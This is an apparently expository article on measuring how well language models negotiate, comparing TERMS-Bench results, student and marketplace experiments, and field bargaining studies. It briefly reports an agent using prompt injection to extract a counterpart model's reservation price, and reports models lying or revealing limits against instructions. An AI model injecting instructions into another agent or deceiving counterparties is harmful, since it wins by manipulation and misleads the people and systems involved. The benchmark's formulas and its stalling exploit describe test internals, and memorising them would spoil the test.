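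They recommend reporting four results together: how often each group failed to agree, whether the experimental condition predicts failure, the average over agreements alone, and the average with impasses included at their known value. For a language model, these correspond to the deal rate, a test of whether it differs between models, the surplus share, and captured surplus. Reporting all four would make a case like X's easy to notice, but each model's surplus share would still be averaged over a different set of deals.

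A few researchers have tried to correct that average. Bowles, Babcock and McGinn used a method by the economist James Heckman in 2005, which models the chance of an agreement and then adjusts the results for it. Such methods work best with a factor that affects whether the parties agree but not the price. These factors are rare in bargaining, because almost anything that makes a negotiator keener to agree also changes the price it will accept. The trimming procedure in *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection* doesn't need such a factor, but it produces a range instead of a single estimate.

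Another approach is to prevent impasses. Schweinsberg and colleagues describe a comparison of American and Taiwanese negotiators in which 29 percent of the first study's negotiations failed, 15 in the Taiwanese group and 2 in the American group. Because the researchers analysed only the agreements, they excluded far more Taiwanese negotiations than American ones. In a second study, they told negotiators that the goal was to reach an agreement, and only one of 87 negotiations failed. Similar instructions would make the surplus shares of language models easier to compare, but they would also change how the models bargain and might lead them to accept deals they should refuse.

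## Tests against a fixed, programmed counterpart

When two models bargain, each one's score depends partly on the other. Researchers can avoid this by having every model negotiate with the same program. Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, did this in TERMS-Bench, published in May 2026. They know the program's hidden limit and every formula it uses, so they can calculate how well a model could have done. All 13 models tested are older than the strongest models available in December 2026.

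Each model played the same 1,800 scenarios, half as buyer and half as seller, and opened the bargaining in half of them. Prices run from $0 to $100, and a negotiation lasts up to ten rounds, according to the TERMS-Bench website. A third of the scenarios are ordinary and feasible, a third are feasible with a more urgent counterpart, and a third are infeasible. In each scenario, the programmed counterpart has a hidden limit, an urgency between 0 and 1, and a stance (conciliatory, neutral or aggressive).

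### How the program bargains

The program accepts any offer within its own limit with a probability that depends on a score g:

chance of accepting = 1 / (1 + e^(−g))

g = 6f + u − 2 × (1 − √(k/10)) + adjustments for the model's recent offers

Here u is the urgency, k is the round, and f is how far the offer is inside the program's limit, as a fraction of the price range. Suppose the program is a neutral seller with a limit of $40 and an urgency of 0.5. In round one, it has a 65 percent chance of accepting $65 and a 30 percent chance of accepting $40, which would give it no surplus. By round ten, the chance of accepting $40 rises to 62 percent.

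If the program doesn't accept, it usually makes a counteroffer that moves part of the way from its last price to its limit. With an urgency of 0.5, a neutral program covers 26 percent of the remaining distance each time, a conciliatory one 36 percent and an aggressive one 16 percent, plus some random noise. The program moves less if the model has been conceding quickly. A model that gives up $10 a round can stop an aggressive program from conceding at all.

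The program can also walk away, but only from round five onwards and only if the model's latest offer is beyond the program's limit. The probability depends on the round and on how far beyond the limit the offer is:

| Offer beyond the program's limit by | Rounds 1–4 | Round 5 | Round 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 0% | 1.5% | 4.7% |
| $5 | 0% | 4.7% | 14.2% |
| $10 | 0% | 18.2% | 42.6% |
| $20 | 0% | 81.8% | 93.7% |

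Six types of counterpart use these formulas with different settings. Four of them each pair one of two bargaining styles, which differ in how strongly they react to the model's recent offers, with one of two message styles, informative or noncommittal. The fifth type has noisy prices and messages, and the sixth is hostile. The model isn't told which type it faces.

The program first chooses its action and price, then a tone and posture, such as negative and pressing. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 writes one to three sentences to match, but can't change the action or price. The tested model's messages don't affect the program because none of the formulas include them, so persuasive skill doesn't improve a model's results here.

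### Similar deal rates, different shares

The last three rows of the table below are simple rules that concede a fixed percentage of the remaining distance to their own limit with each offer. The last column compares each result with a computed reference policy, explained later.

| Negotiator | Deal rate | Surplus share | Captured surplus | Percentage of reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 69.9% | 69.4% | 76.3% |
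| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 72.1% | 68.6% | 76.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.2% | 67.2% | 66.0% | 72.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 99.8% | 64.1% | 64.0% | 69.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7% | 64.1% | 63.9% | 69.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 97.5% | 63.3% | 61.8% | 69.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 61.1% | 60.6% | 66.6% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 98.2% | 61.4% | 60.4% | 67.7% |
| Grok 4.20 | 99.1% | 60.6% | 60.1% | 65.9% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 97.1% | 61.4% | 59.7% | 66.7% |
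| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 53.5% | 53.1% | 59.4% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 52.3% | 52.2% | 56.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 36.3% | 18.9% | 22.2% |
| 30% rule | 99.9% | 38.7% | 38.7% | 42.7% |
| 10% rule | 94.5% | 30.7% | 29.0% | 33.3% |
| 1% rule | 92.2% | 29.6% | 27.3% | 31.3% |

Every model except GPT-4o-mini closed at least 95 percent of feasible deals, so the deal rate is almost useless for judging which of them bargains better. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro and the 30 percent rule both closed 99.9 percent, but Doubao captured 13 percentage points more of the surplus.

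GPT-4o-mini missed 574 feasible deals, and in every case it ended the negotiation itself. In one, it was a seller with a minimum price of $30.90, facing a buyer with a maximum of $51.60. It opened at $90, received one counteroffer and quit.

GLM-5.1 missed deals for a different reason, and without those misses it would have ranked first on captured surplus. It closed every feasible deal as a buyer but only 90.2 percent as a seller. The published counts imply that the program walked away in nearly all of its 59 failures, evidently because GLM-5.1 was still asking for more than the buyer could pay after round four.

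Twelve of the 13 models bargained harder as sellers, keeping a larger share of the surplus, and none closed more deals in that role. Claude Opus 4.7's share was 13.6 points higher as a seller and its deal rate 3.3 points lower, for a net gain of 11.1 points in captured surplus. Because the program treats buyers and sellers alike, comparing one model's results in the two roles gives a clearer sign of a trade-off between share and deal rate than comparing different models. Zhang and colleagues can't tell whether the models have learned that sellers ask for a lot, or whether the limits of the price range leave sellers more room.

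The rankings also depend on how hard the scenarios are. Zhang and colleagues sorted the feasible scenarios into fifths by difficulty, based mainly on the width of the zone of possible agreement (ZOPA). Claude Opus 4.6 captured 78 percent of the surplus in the easiest fifth and 45 percent in the hardest, while GLM-5.1 fell from 79 to 40 percent. Gemini 3.1 Pro captured the most in the hardest fifth, at 51 percent.

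The program's messages affected the models. All 13 captured less surplus from the types with informative messages than from those with noncommittal ones, even though both groups set their prices in the same way. The difference ranged from 0.9 points for GPT-5.4 to 7.2 for GPT-5.5. In a separate test without messages, Claude Opus 4.6's surplus share rose from 67.8 to 71.8 percent and Grok 4.20's from 59.6 to 63.5, while their deal rates hardly changed. Zhang and colleagues conclude that friendly messages lead models to concede too much and that pressure makes them bargain erratically.

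### How little hard bargaining costs

The deal rates are high partly because of how the program works. In a feasible scenario, it never walks away from an offer it could accept without a loss, and delay doesn't reduce the value of a deal. A model that keeps negotiating and eventually offers a price inside the ZOPA will therefore almost always get a deal. Even the crude rules had deal rates of at least 92 percent.

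In the first four rounds, extreme offers carry no risk of a walk-away. When the neutral seller with a limit of $40 opens against a buyer with a limit of $65, its first price averages about $65.50. If the buyer responds with four offers too low to accept, the seller comes down to roughly $58.90, $54.00, $50.30 and $47.70. A buyer that takes the first price inside its limit keeps about 25 percent of the surplus. One that waits for the fourth counteroffer and accepts it in round five keeps about 69 percent, almost the same as Claude Opus 4.6's average share.

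The same stalling buyer would keep about 40 percent of the surplus against an aggressive seller and 86 percent against a conciliatory one, with an average of 65 percent over the three seller stances. If the buyer opens, it receives one fewer concession and the average falls to about 55 percent. These figures assume typical opening offers and ignore the noise, so a full simulation would give somewhat different results. But they suggest that a rule with no understanding of its counterpart could match models in the middle of the table.

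The 1 percent rule did badly even though it looks like a stalling strategy. In virtually all of its deals, it accepted the program's price, which suggests that it took the first price inside its limit. Its surplus share of 29.6 percent is close to the 25 percent in the example. The three rules are therefore weak opponents for the models to beat.

An experiment with the model's instructions also shows that hard bargaining captures more surplus. Zhang and colleagues used GEPA, which has a language model repeatedly rewrite a prompt, to improve the strategic advice given to GPT-5. On 1,800 new negotiations, the average score rose from 0.674 to 0.776. A third of this score is nearly automatic because it gives full marks for leaving an infeasible scenario. Without that third, captured surplus rose from about 51 to 66 percent, while the deal rate in feasible scenarios fell by about ten points. This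 15-point gain exceeds the gap between first and tenth place in the main table, where all models shared the same instructions, so better instructions could change the ranking.

Real counterparts often react badly to extreme offers, even when a deal is possible. If the program could leave at any time, or sometimes broke off talks after an insulting first offer, hard bargaining would be riskier and deal rates would probably differ more between models. The present results are good evidence that the models can reach agreement with a patient counterpart, but weak evidence that they can avoid pushing an impatient one too far.

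The infeasible scenarios have a similar weakness. The 13 models made only one deal in 7,800 infeasible negotiations, but the program left first in most of them. Claude Opus 4.6 ended only 5.7 percent of its infeasible negotiations, while GPT-4o-mini ended all of them. Waiting carried no penalty, so staying was not a mistake, but it doesn't show that Claude detected the lack of a zone of possible agreement (ZOPA).

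Some models risked a loss in ways that their deal rates don't show. Qwen3.6-Plus made an offer beyond its own limit or broke another critical rule in 2.1 percent of all negotiations, Grok 4.20 did so in 1.5 percent, and GLM-5.1 in 1.3 percent. Nearly all of these offers led to no deal because they were still unacceptable to the program.

### The computed best policy

Because the formulas are known, Zhang and colleagues can compute a reference policy. It starts with probabilities for the program's possible limits, urgencies and stances, and updates them after each reply with Bayes' rule. It then works backwards from the last round, where no deal is worth zero. For each possible offer, it calculates

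value of an offer = chance of acceptance × gain + chance of a counteroffer × value of continuing

and averages the result over the possible types of counterpart. It compares the best offer with accepting the current price or leaving, and picks whichever is worth most. The reference also sees the program's tone and posture directly, whereas a model has to infer them from the message. It is the best policy for this particular program, up to the approximations in the calculation, and not an estimate of how well an expert human would do.

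Zhang and colleagues describe the percentage-of-reference column as perfectly correlated with surplus share, but it is not in their results. GPT-4o-mini and the 30 percent rule have similar surplus shares, 36.3 and 38.7 percent, but reach 22.2 and 42.7 percent of the reference. The column matches each negotiator's average gain in dollars over all 1,800 scenarios, divided by about $15.20. It therefore gives more weight to deals with more money at stake and counts failed deals as zero.

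The median ZOPA is $24.60 wide and a third of the scenarios have none, so roughly $16.40 is available per negotiation. The reference earns about 93 percent of that. Claude Opus 4.6 earns 76.3 percent as much as the reference, or about 71 percent of the available money. In dollars, GLM-5.1 gains slightly more on average ($11.70 compared with $11.62 for Claude), but the difference is well within the margin of error.

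To find out why a model falls short of the reference, Zhang and colleagues gave it extra information in two steps. First they supplied the correct probabilities for the program's hidden traits, then the traits themselves, including its limit. The gap splits into three parts:

- Inference is the improvement from receiving the correct probabilities.
- Uncertainty is the further improvement from learning the actual traits.
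- Control is whatever gap to the reference remains.

| Model | Inference | Uncertainty | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18% | 53% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1% | 130% | −31% |
| Grok 4.20 | 18% | 82% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | −6% | 8% | 98% |

The negative control figure means that Claude Opus 4.7 beat the reference once it was given the program's limit. Zhang and colleagues attribute such results to the reference's simplified grid of possible values. A simpler explanation is that the reference, as they define it, works from probabilities and isn't given the actual limit. The last step therefore compares a model that has the limit with a reference that doesn't, so a control figure near zero doesn't prove that a model uses its information well.

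A test on GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini avoids this problem by comparing each model only with itself. Without messages, GPT-5 captured 55.8 percent of the surplus. Seeing the program's formulas raised this to 61.0 percent, and learning the counterpart's type, urgency and stance raised it to 63.6 percent. When GPT-5 also learned the counterpart's limit, it captured 96.7 percent, which is close to what the formulas allow. For example, a neutral program of the less reactive kind, with an urgency of 0.5, has a 99.9 percent chance of accepting an offer exactly at its limit if the model repeats the offer for ten rounds.

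GPT-4o-mini captured 20.1 percent of the surplus without knowing its counterpart's limit and 18.2 percent when it knew the limit. Its main problem is how it uses information, whereas GPT-5 mostly lacked the limit itself, which counterparts don't normally reveal.

### Limits based on Amazon prices

Zhang and colleagues repeated the test on 11 of the models, using price histories for 831 Amazon products. The ranking by captured surplus was much the same, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means an identical order. Claude Opus 4.6 stayed first, and its share rose from 69.4 to 71.0 percent. GLM-5.1 fell from 68.6 to 62.5 percent, Qwen3.6-Plus from 60.4 to 49.2 percent, and GPT-4o-mini from 18.9 to 8.6 percent.

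The program's formulas stayed the same with the Amazon prices, but the median price range grew from $100 to $1,694, while the median ZOPA was only $28.80 wide. Since the program measures offers as a fraction of the price range, a price's position within the ZOPA now barely affects its decisions. In round one, giving the neutral program all of a typical ZOPA's surplus instead of none raises the chance of acceptance from 30 to 65 percent in the main test, but only from 30 to 31 percent with the Amazon prices.

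Overreaching is also much less likely to end the negotiation. In round five, an offer that misses the program's limit by the full width of a typical ZOPA leads to a walk-away less than 2 percent of the time here, compared with about 95 percent in the main test. Stalling works less well for buyers, though. A seller program may open hundreds of dollars above its limit and still be outside the ZOPA in round ten, so the buyer has to find a realistic price itself.

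The product information makes it easier to find a price both sides can accept. In feasible scenarios, the researchers set the seller's limit below a public reference price and the buyer's limit above it. In infeasible scenarios, they did the reverse. If the reference is the average price shown to the model, offering that average is always within both sides' limits when a deal is possible. The model can also tell whether a deal is possible from its own limit. For a product that averages $100, a buyer with a limit of $115 is in a feasible scenario and one with a limit of $92 is not.

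None of the 11 models made a deal in an infeasible scenario. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the realistic product context, but the shortcut could explain it equally well. The test shows that the ranking holds after a large change in prices, but it can't establish how the models would do with real Amazon sellers, because the counterpart is still the same program.

### Counting profit

In the commercial version, where a merchant buys goods to resell, five negotiators faced the same 192 scenarios, with orders of 1 to 50 units:

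| Negotiator | Total profit | Average margin on closed deals | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $68,592 | 41.4% | 29.3% |
| 30% rule | $48,776 | 31.8% | 49.8% |
| 10% rule | $41,473 | 30.2% | 57.3% |
| 1% rule | $37,111 | 26.1% | 61.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | $19,786 | 26.6% | 79.7% |

GPT-4o-mini ranks just above the 1 percent rule on average margin, but it earned little more than half as much because it left 66 percent of the negotiations without a deal, compared with 33 to 35 percent for the others. Regret reflects those failures, but it gives large orders much more weight than small ones, so a few orders could have a large influence on it. Zhang and colleagues report no margins of error for regret.

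GPT-4o-mini also lost money on 32.6 percent of the deals it made. The test may cause some losses because it sets the merchant's limit from the resale value, the handling cost and a minimum margin, but leaves out fixed overhead. With a minimum margin of $2 per unit and an overhead of $50, a merchant who buys ten units exactly at its limit loses $30. This omission may explain why the 1 and 10 percent rules each lost money on 2.1 percent of their deals, but GPT-4o-mini's loss rate is far too high for it to be the main cause.

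A final version links 50 negotiations into one session. The merchant starts with $100, pays $8 per negotiation plus $1 per round, and goes bankrupt if its balance falls below zero. Unlike in the main test, stalling now costs money. It deals repeatedly with five suppliers and carries its own notes about them forward. Each model played four sessions:

| Model | Average final balance | Standard error | Sessions without bankruptcy |
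|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | $443 | $60 | 4 of 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $416 | $36 | 4 of 4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | $410 | $53 | 4 of 4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $396 | $38 | 4 of 4 |
| GPT-5.5 | $380 | $55 | 4 of 4 |
| Grok 4.20 | $110 | $49 | 3 of 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | $21 | $17 | 2 of 4 |

The standard errors are too large for the order of the first five models to mean much. Zhang and colleagues stress that the best final balance is about 21 times the worst, which they attribute to small errors that add up over a session. Much of that ratio comes from subtracting the same costs from every model's profit. At a typical cost of $11 per negotiation, GLM-5.1 earned roughly $890 per session before costs, 1.6 times Grok 4.20's total of about $560, but its final balance was four times as high.

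Grok 4.20 and GPT-5.5 captured 60.1 and 60.6 percent of the surplus in the main test, but finished $270 apart here. Four sessions are too few to tell how much of that gap is due to chance, but a company with little cash would want to know the risk of bankruptcy as well as the average gain per deal.

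## Human negotiators and real marketplaces

A program like the one in TERMS-Bench follows fixed formulas, while a person may take offence at a low offer or lose interest. Several researchers have therefore compared models with people, or let models trade on people's behalf. These studies are closer to real use but harder to score, because deal rate and surplus share both depend on reservation prices, which researchers can assign to students in a classroom exercise but not to people selling their own bicycles.

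### Students against GPT-5

In *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), students negotiated with OpenAI's GPT-5 at the end of an MBA negotiation course. In a case called Main Street, the student played the seller of a property and GPT-5 played the buyer, and they negotiated only over price. In some randomly chosen sessions, GPT-5 also had a harness, software that made it track what the student seemed to want and plan each round.

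The 89 sessions produced 82 deals, a deal rate of 92.1 percent. In a subset of 68 deals, balanced by who spoke first and whether GPT-5 had the harness, GPT-5 kept 60.3 percent of the surplus and the students kept 39.7 percent. If those deals are typical, GPT-5 captured about 56 percent of the surplus available across all 89 sessions, and the students about 37 percent. Every session used the same case, so GPT-5 can't have raised its share by making deals only when the bargaining zone was wide. A bigger problem is that the students were always the sellers, so the result may partly reflect an advantage of being the buyer.

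The other case, Top Talent, was a job offer with seven issues. Students played either role, and their teachers had just coached them on this kind of negotiation. They reached a deal in 51 of 55 sessions (92.7 percent) and kept 53.8 percent of the surplus in the 40 of those deals where it was measured. The difference from GPT-5's share could be due to chance, though 40 deals could easily be too few to detect a modest advantage for either side.

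When a negotiation covers several issues, the parties can also increase the total gain. In a third case, 23 pairs of students averaged 0.874 on a normalised measure of joint surplus. Two copies of GPT-5 averaged 0.960. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 0.800 without the harness and 0.903 with it.

PieArena also ranks 13 models that negotiated with each other. Their deal rates ranged from 78.9 percent for Baidu's ERNIE-4.5 to 96.5 percent for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast. The ranking uses the difference between the two sides' shares. If a failed negotiation counts as zero for both sides, the ranking scores it the same as an even split, which is also a weakness of Bradley–Terry ratings that treat no deal as a draw.

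### People and models selling the same house

Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, reused the house sale from *Language of Bargaining*, with its records of people bargaining. The seller's limit is $225,000 and the buyer's is $235,000. Four OpenAI models each negotiated 100 times with a copy of themselves. The seller's shares below are calculated from the median prices:

| Negotiators | Median price with messages | Seller's share at that price | Median price with numbers only | Seller's share at that price |
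|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | $230,000 | 50% | $230,000 | 50% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | $228,500 | 35% | $228,000 | 30% |
| o4-mini | $226,300 | 13% | $226,000 | 10% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | $225,000 | 0% | $225,000 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | $225,000 | 0% | $225,000 | 0% |

This comparison also covers only negotiations that ended in agreement, because only completed deals have a price. The median prices don't show how often the models failed to reach a deal, so they aren't enough to calculate captured surplus.

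A price of $225,000 is the worst possible result for the seller and the best for the buyer, and the same model played both roles. Shah and colleagues report that some sellers often revealed their reservation price early, against their instructions. The models also responded badly to changes in bargaining power. In one set of tests, the instructions gave the seller either a good alternative and plenty of time or a poor alternative and little time. Two copies of o4-mini settled at a median of $226,300 when the seller was strong and $235,000 when it was weak, although a stronger seller should get a higher price. GPT-4.1-mini settled at $232,500 in both cases.

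Shah and colleagues conclude that better models don't negotiate better. Four small models from one company are weak evidence for that, and GPT-5's results against the students suggest otherwise. All of these models are much weaker than the strongest ones of December 2026.

### Warm and dominant instructions

Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues organised a competition in which people wrote the instructions for negotiating agents. According to Liang and Xu, 286 people took part and their agents completed 182,812 negotiations. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) describes the results. They date from March 2025, so the agents used much older models than today's.

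Warm agents, whose style was friendly and considerate, reached agreement more often and created more value when there were several issues to trade off. Dominant agents, whose style was forceful, were especially good at claiming value. Long conversations tended to end without a deal, and they were more common with dominant agents.

Vaccaro and colleagues analysed the results both for all negotiations and for completed deals only, which matters for any style that claims more per deal but closes fewer deals.

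The number of negotiations makes the evidence on style look stronger than it is. If each person entered one agent, the comparison of styles rests on 286 sets of instructions, each used in almost 1,300 negotiations. People who wrote warm instructions may also have written instructions that were better in other ways.

In PieArena, models with better reputation scores than their counterparts tended to claim less of the surplus. A difference of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 was associated with a share about 2.3 points smaller. Models lied more often when price was the only issue. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a lie rate of 50.4 percent in those negotiations and 23.3 percent in the others. Lying was associated with only a small advantage. If the published estimate refers to the full range from never lying to always lying, the difference between Gemini 3 Pro's lie rate of 39.9 percent and Grok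 4's 11.3 percent would correspond to less than one extra point of surplus for Gemini 3 Pro.

Some tactics in Vaccaro's competition had little to do with persuasion. *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes an agent that tried to make its counterpart reveal private information by prompt injection, that is, by putting instructions for the other model into a message. If such an attack exposes a reservation price, the attacker's surplus share will probably rise, and the score will look the same as one from skilful bargaining.

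### A score fitted to people's choices

Human preferences can also help to decide what a good result is. Oh and colleagues built AgoraBench, which has nine market settings, including monopoly, payment by instalments and sellers with a bad reputation. They score buyers with MERIT, the measure that served as a training target earlier:

MERIT = 1.0139 × surplus share + 0.8812 × price reduction + 1.1049 × similarity

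Price reduction measures how much of the gap between the seller's opening price and cost the buyer has won. Similarity is 1 if the buyer gets exactly the item it set out to buy.

In one AgoraBench setting, the buyer has a budget of $550 and wants a DSLR camera. The seller also has a digital camera that costs it $400 and opens at $550, and a film camera that costs it $250 and opens at $400. Suppose the buyer can get $100 off either of these:

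| | Digital camera at $450 | Film camera at $300 |
|---|---|---|
| Surplus share | 66.7% | 83.3% |
| Price reduction | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Similarity to a DSLR | 0.778 | 0.575 |
| MERIT | 2.12 | 2.07 |

The film camera has a higher surplus share, but the digital camera gets the better MERIT score because it is closer to what the buyer wanted. The surplus share uses the whole $550 budget as the buyer's limit for either camera. Someone who wants a DSLR might never pay $550 for a film camera, so its 83.3 percent share is probably too high. The similarity term partly corrects for this.

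To set the weights, Oh and colleagues surveyed 180 people, 20 for each of nine products. Each person saw 20 pairs of negotiations and chose the better one in each pair from the buyer's point of view. The researchers then used the Bradley–Terry method to fit the weights so that the negotiations people preferred would score higher. MERIT predicted people's choices with an area under the ROC curve of 0.80, compared with 0.68 for profit alone. On this measure, guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

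The survey is reasonable evidence that people care about more than price, but its design favoured MERIT. Half of the pairs involved two different products, and the instructions told people to consider product features, which profit alone doesn't measure. The participants were also judging other people's purchases and had no money at stake.

The score for a failed negotiation didn't come from the survey. Oh and colleagues set it to zero, which they describe as a standard assumption in economics. Average MERIT therefore equals the deal rate multiplied by the average score in completed deals. Across the nine settings, GPT-4o averaged 1.247 with a deal rate of 83.9 percent, and Gemini 1.5 Flash averaged 1.044 with a deal rate of 69.6 percent. Dividing each score by its deal rate gives about 1.49 and 1.50 per completed deal. Flash's lower average comes from closing fewer deals, which MERIT alone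 doesn't show.

### Trading real belongings

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a December 2025 experiment in which 69 of the company's employees let Claude buy and sell their belongings. Claude first interviewed each person about what they wanted to sell, their asking and minimum prices, what they wanted to buy and how much they would pay. These stated prices replaced the reservation prices that researchers assign in a simulation. Each agent then had $100 to spend and traded on Slack without consulting its owner.

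Anthropic ran the market four times with the same people and items, and carried out the trades from only one run. Everyone had Claude Opus 4.5 in two of the runs. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting either Opus or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The table gives the estimated effect of having Opus instead of Haiku:

| Result | Effect of Opus 4.5 | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | +2.07 | 0.001 |
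| Chance that a listed item sells | +6.6 percentage points | 0.057 |
| Price received as a seller | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
| Price paid as a buyer | −$2.45 | 0.015 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the choice of model had no effect. The price effects are substantial relative to the median price of $12. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

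None of these figures is a deal rate or a surplus share. The run that counted produced 186 deals from more than 500 listed items, but some items may have gone unsold without any negotiation because nobody wanted them. The price effects also come only from completed sales. Anthropic compared sales of the same item, which removes differences between items, but it warns that Opus may have found better trading partners. If so, part of the price difference reflects whom Opus dealt with rather than how well it bargained.

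Liang and Xu found a similar advantage for the stronger model when both came from the same company. Against a GPT-5.2 seller, replacing a GPT-5.2 buyer with GPT-5-mini lowered the buyer's share from 37.9 to 35.2 percent. When the models came from different companies, the stronger one didn't always get the larger share. Since Opus and Haiku are both Anthropic models, Project Deal can't show whether its result extends to other companies' models.

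The closest measure to surplus share in Project Deal is the fraction of the gap between a seller's minimum and asking prices that the agent obtained. This fraction doesn't depend on what the buyer would have paid. If a seller with a minimum of $40 and an asking price of $60 sells for $55, the agent has obtained 75 percent of the gap. But if the buyer would have paid up to $100, the seller's surplus share is only 25 percent.

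Anthropic used this fraction to check whether aggressive instructions helped sellers. Items from aggressive sellers sold for about $6 more, but those sellers had also stated asking prices about $26 higher. After accounting for this, the remaining difference was about $1 and could be due to chance. Aggressive instructions also raised an item's chance of selling by an estimated 5.2 percentage points, but the p-value of 0.43 implies a margin of error of about 13 points, so the experiment was too small to rule out fairly large effects in either direction.

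People with the weaker model, Haiku, didn't notice that they were worse off. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, Haiku's deals received an average rating of 4.06 and Opus's 4.05. Satisfaction surveys are therefore a poor substitute for measuring surplus.

### When an agent misunderstands its owner

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (September 2026) is a more controlled follow-up. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and chatted with Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read. Their agents then pitched and traded the books. Each person also ranked ten books, and this ranking served in place of private values. Anthropic reran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, and found that the model affected the results more than the instructions did.

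According to 凤凰网, agents instructed to be tough did slightly better. Some cooperative agents accepted a book their owner ranked lower so that everyone would get one. A simple deal rate would count that as a success because it ignores how the owner ranked the book.

The agents' rankings agreed with their owners' on 61 percent of pairs. Ten books make 45 pairs, so an agent ordered about 27 of them correctly, compared with 22 or 23 by guessing. If an agent swaps a book for one it ranks higher, and the two are a typical pair, its owner will prefer the original book 39 percent of the time.

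A simple model shows how much this could matter for surplus. Suppose a person's liking for each book and the agent's estimate of it follow a joint normal distribution with correlation r. The probability that both put a random pair in the same order is

probability of a match = 1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

A match of 61 percent gives r = sin(0.11π), or about 0.34. Suppose the agent negotiates perfectly and always gets the book it rates highest. On average, the owner gets only 34 percent of the improvement they would have got from their real favourite, compared with a random book. The figure would be 100 percent if measured by the agent's own estimates.

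The actual loss depends on which books are available and whether the agent is better at spotting strong preferences than weak ones. Still, the calculation fits Anthropic's finding that the market fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about their owners, which better negotiating would not fix.

The same mistake can occur with prices. Suppose an agent believes its owner would pay up to $1,400 for the laptop, but the true limit is $1,200. If the agent buys it for $1,300 from a seller whose limit is $900, it will calculate that the owner gained $100, or 20 percent of a $500 surplus, when the owner actually lost $100.

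Project Swap's rankings avoid this error because they come directly from the people, but they can't be used to calculate surplus share. A ranking doesn't show how much more someone likes their first choice than their second, so one person's gain can't be added to another's.

### Why failed deals are hard to classify

Suppose a laptop buyer offers $950, the seller asks for $1,150, and the buyer leaves. If both sides acted sensibly, each limit is somewhere between $950 and $1,150. The same conversation fits two very different situations:

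| Buyer's limit | Seller's limit | Scenario | Result of leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,100 | $1,000 | feasible | the two sides lose $100 |
| $1,000 | $1,100 | infeasible | the two sides avoid a combined loss of $100 |

Without knowing the limits, nobody can tell whether this failure should lower the deal rate. If 100 such negotiations produce 60 deals, the feasible deal rate could be anywhere from 60 percent, if all 40 failures were feasible, to 100 percent, if none were. The surplus share of a completed deal is also unknown, because a sale at $1,050 suggests only that the buyer's limit was at least $1,050 and the seller's was at most that.

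Asking people for their limits helps only if they answer truthfully, and they may mislead their own agent as well as their counterpart. A seller who would accept $900 for the laptop might state a minimum of $1,000 to make the agent hold out for more. If the agent refuses $950, the records show an infeasible scenario and a correct decision, but the seller has missed a $50 gain. If the laptop sells for $1,050, the records show a gain of $50 when the true gain is $150.

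This may have happened in Project Deal. Aggressive sellers asked for $26 more than other people did, a difference larger than the average sale price of $20. They may have owned more valuable things, or they may have exaggerated as a bargaining tactic. We can't tell which from the stated prices alone.

*Measuring Utility by a Single-Response Sequential Method* (Becker, DeGroot and Marschak, 1964) describes a method that experimenters can use to remove a seller's incentive to exaggerate their minimum price. The seller states a minimum, and the experimenter then draws a price at random. If the price is at or above the minimum, the seller must sell at that price. A seller whose true minimum is $900 can't raise the price by stating $1,000, but would lose the sale if the draw fell between the two. A study could apply this method to a random sample of items before the agents start trading, although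 the agents couldn't then trade any items that sold.

### Estimates from eBay and used-car auctions

Economists who study real markets usually infer people's limits from what they do. They assume that nobody accepts a deal that makes them worse off or walks away from an offer that would make them better off. Suppose 100 sellers of similar laptops each receive an offer of $1,000. If 60 accept, 25 leave and 15 make a counteroffer, at least 60 have a limit of $1,000 or less. The 25 who leave have higher limits, and the other 15 could fall in either group. The share of sellers with a limit of $1,000 or less is therefore between 60 and 75 percent.

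Repeating this at many prices, for both buyers and sellers, gives bounds on how often a deal was possible, but it can't determine whether one was possible in any particular failed negotiation. If 50 out of 100 negotiations end in a deal and the bounds imply that between 60 and 80 were feasible, the feasible deal rate is between 62.5 and 83.3 percent.

*The Efficiency of Real-World Bargaining* (Larsen, 2021) applied this approach to about 270,000 sales attempts at wholesale used-car auctions. Each seller sets a secret reserve price. If the bidding doesn't reach it, the highest bidder and the seller can bargain. The auction helps reveal limits, because the highest bidder is presumably willing to pay at least the auction price. Larsen estimates that the bargaining achieved 80 to 91 percent of the surplus possible under the best procedure when limits are private.

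Joint efficiency is different because it divides by the whole surplus. If both limits were uniformly distributed from 0 to 1, the best possible procedure would achieve 84.4 percent of the whole surplus, so 80 to 91 percent of that would be 68 to 77 percent of the whole. Used-car limits are distributed differently, so these figures only illustrate how much the denominator matters.

On eBay, sellers can invite buyers to propose less than the listed price. In *Sequential Bargaining in the Field*, Backus, Blake and colleagues (2020) examined more than 25 million listings with such offers. About a third of the negotiations ended in immediate agreement, while most ended in a delayed agreement or none. People also tended to propose and accept prices halfway between the two latest offers. Such a price doesn't necessarily split the surplus equally. If the laptop seller asks for $1,400 and the buyer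 offers $950, the halfway price is $1,175, which gives the seller 92 percent of the surplus when the seller's limit is $900 and the buyer's is $1,200.
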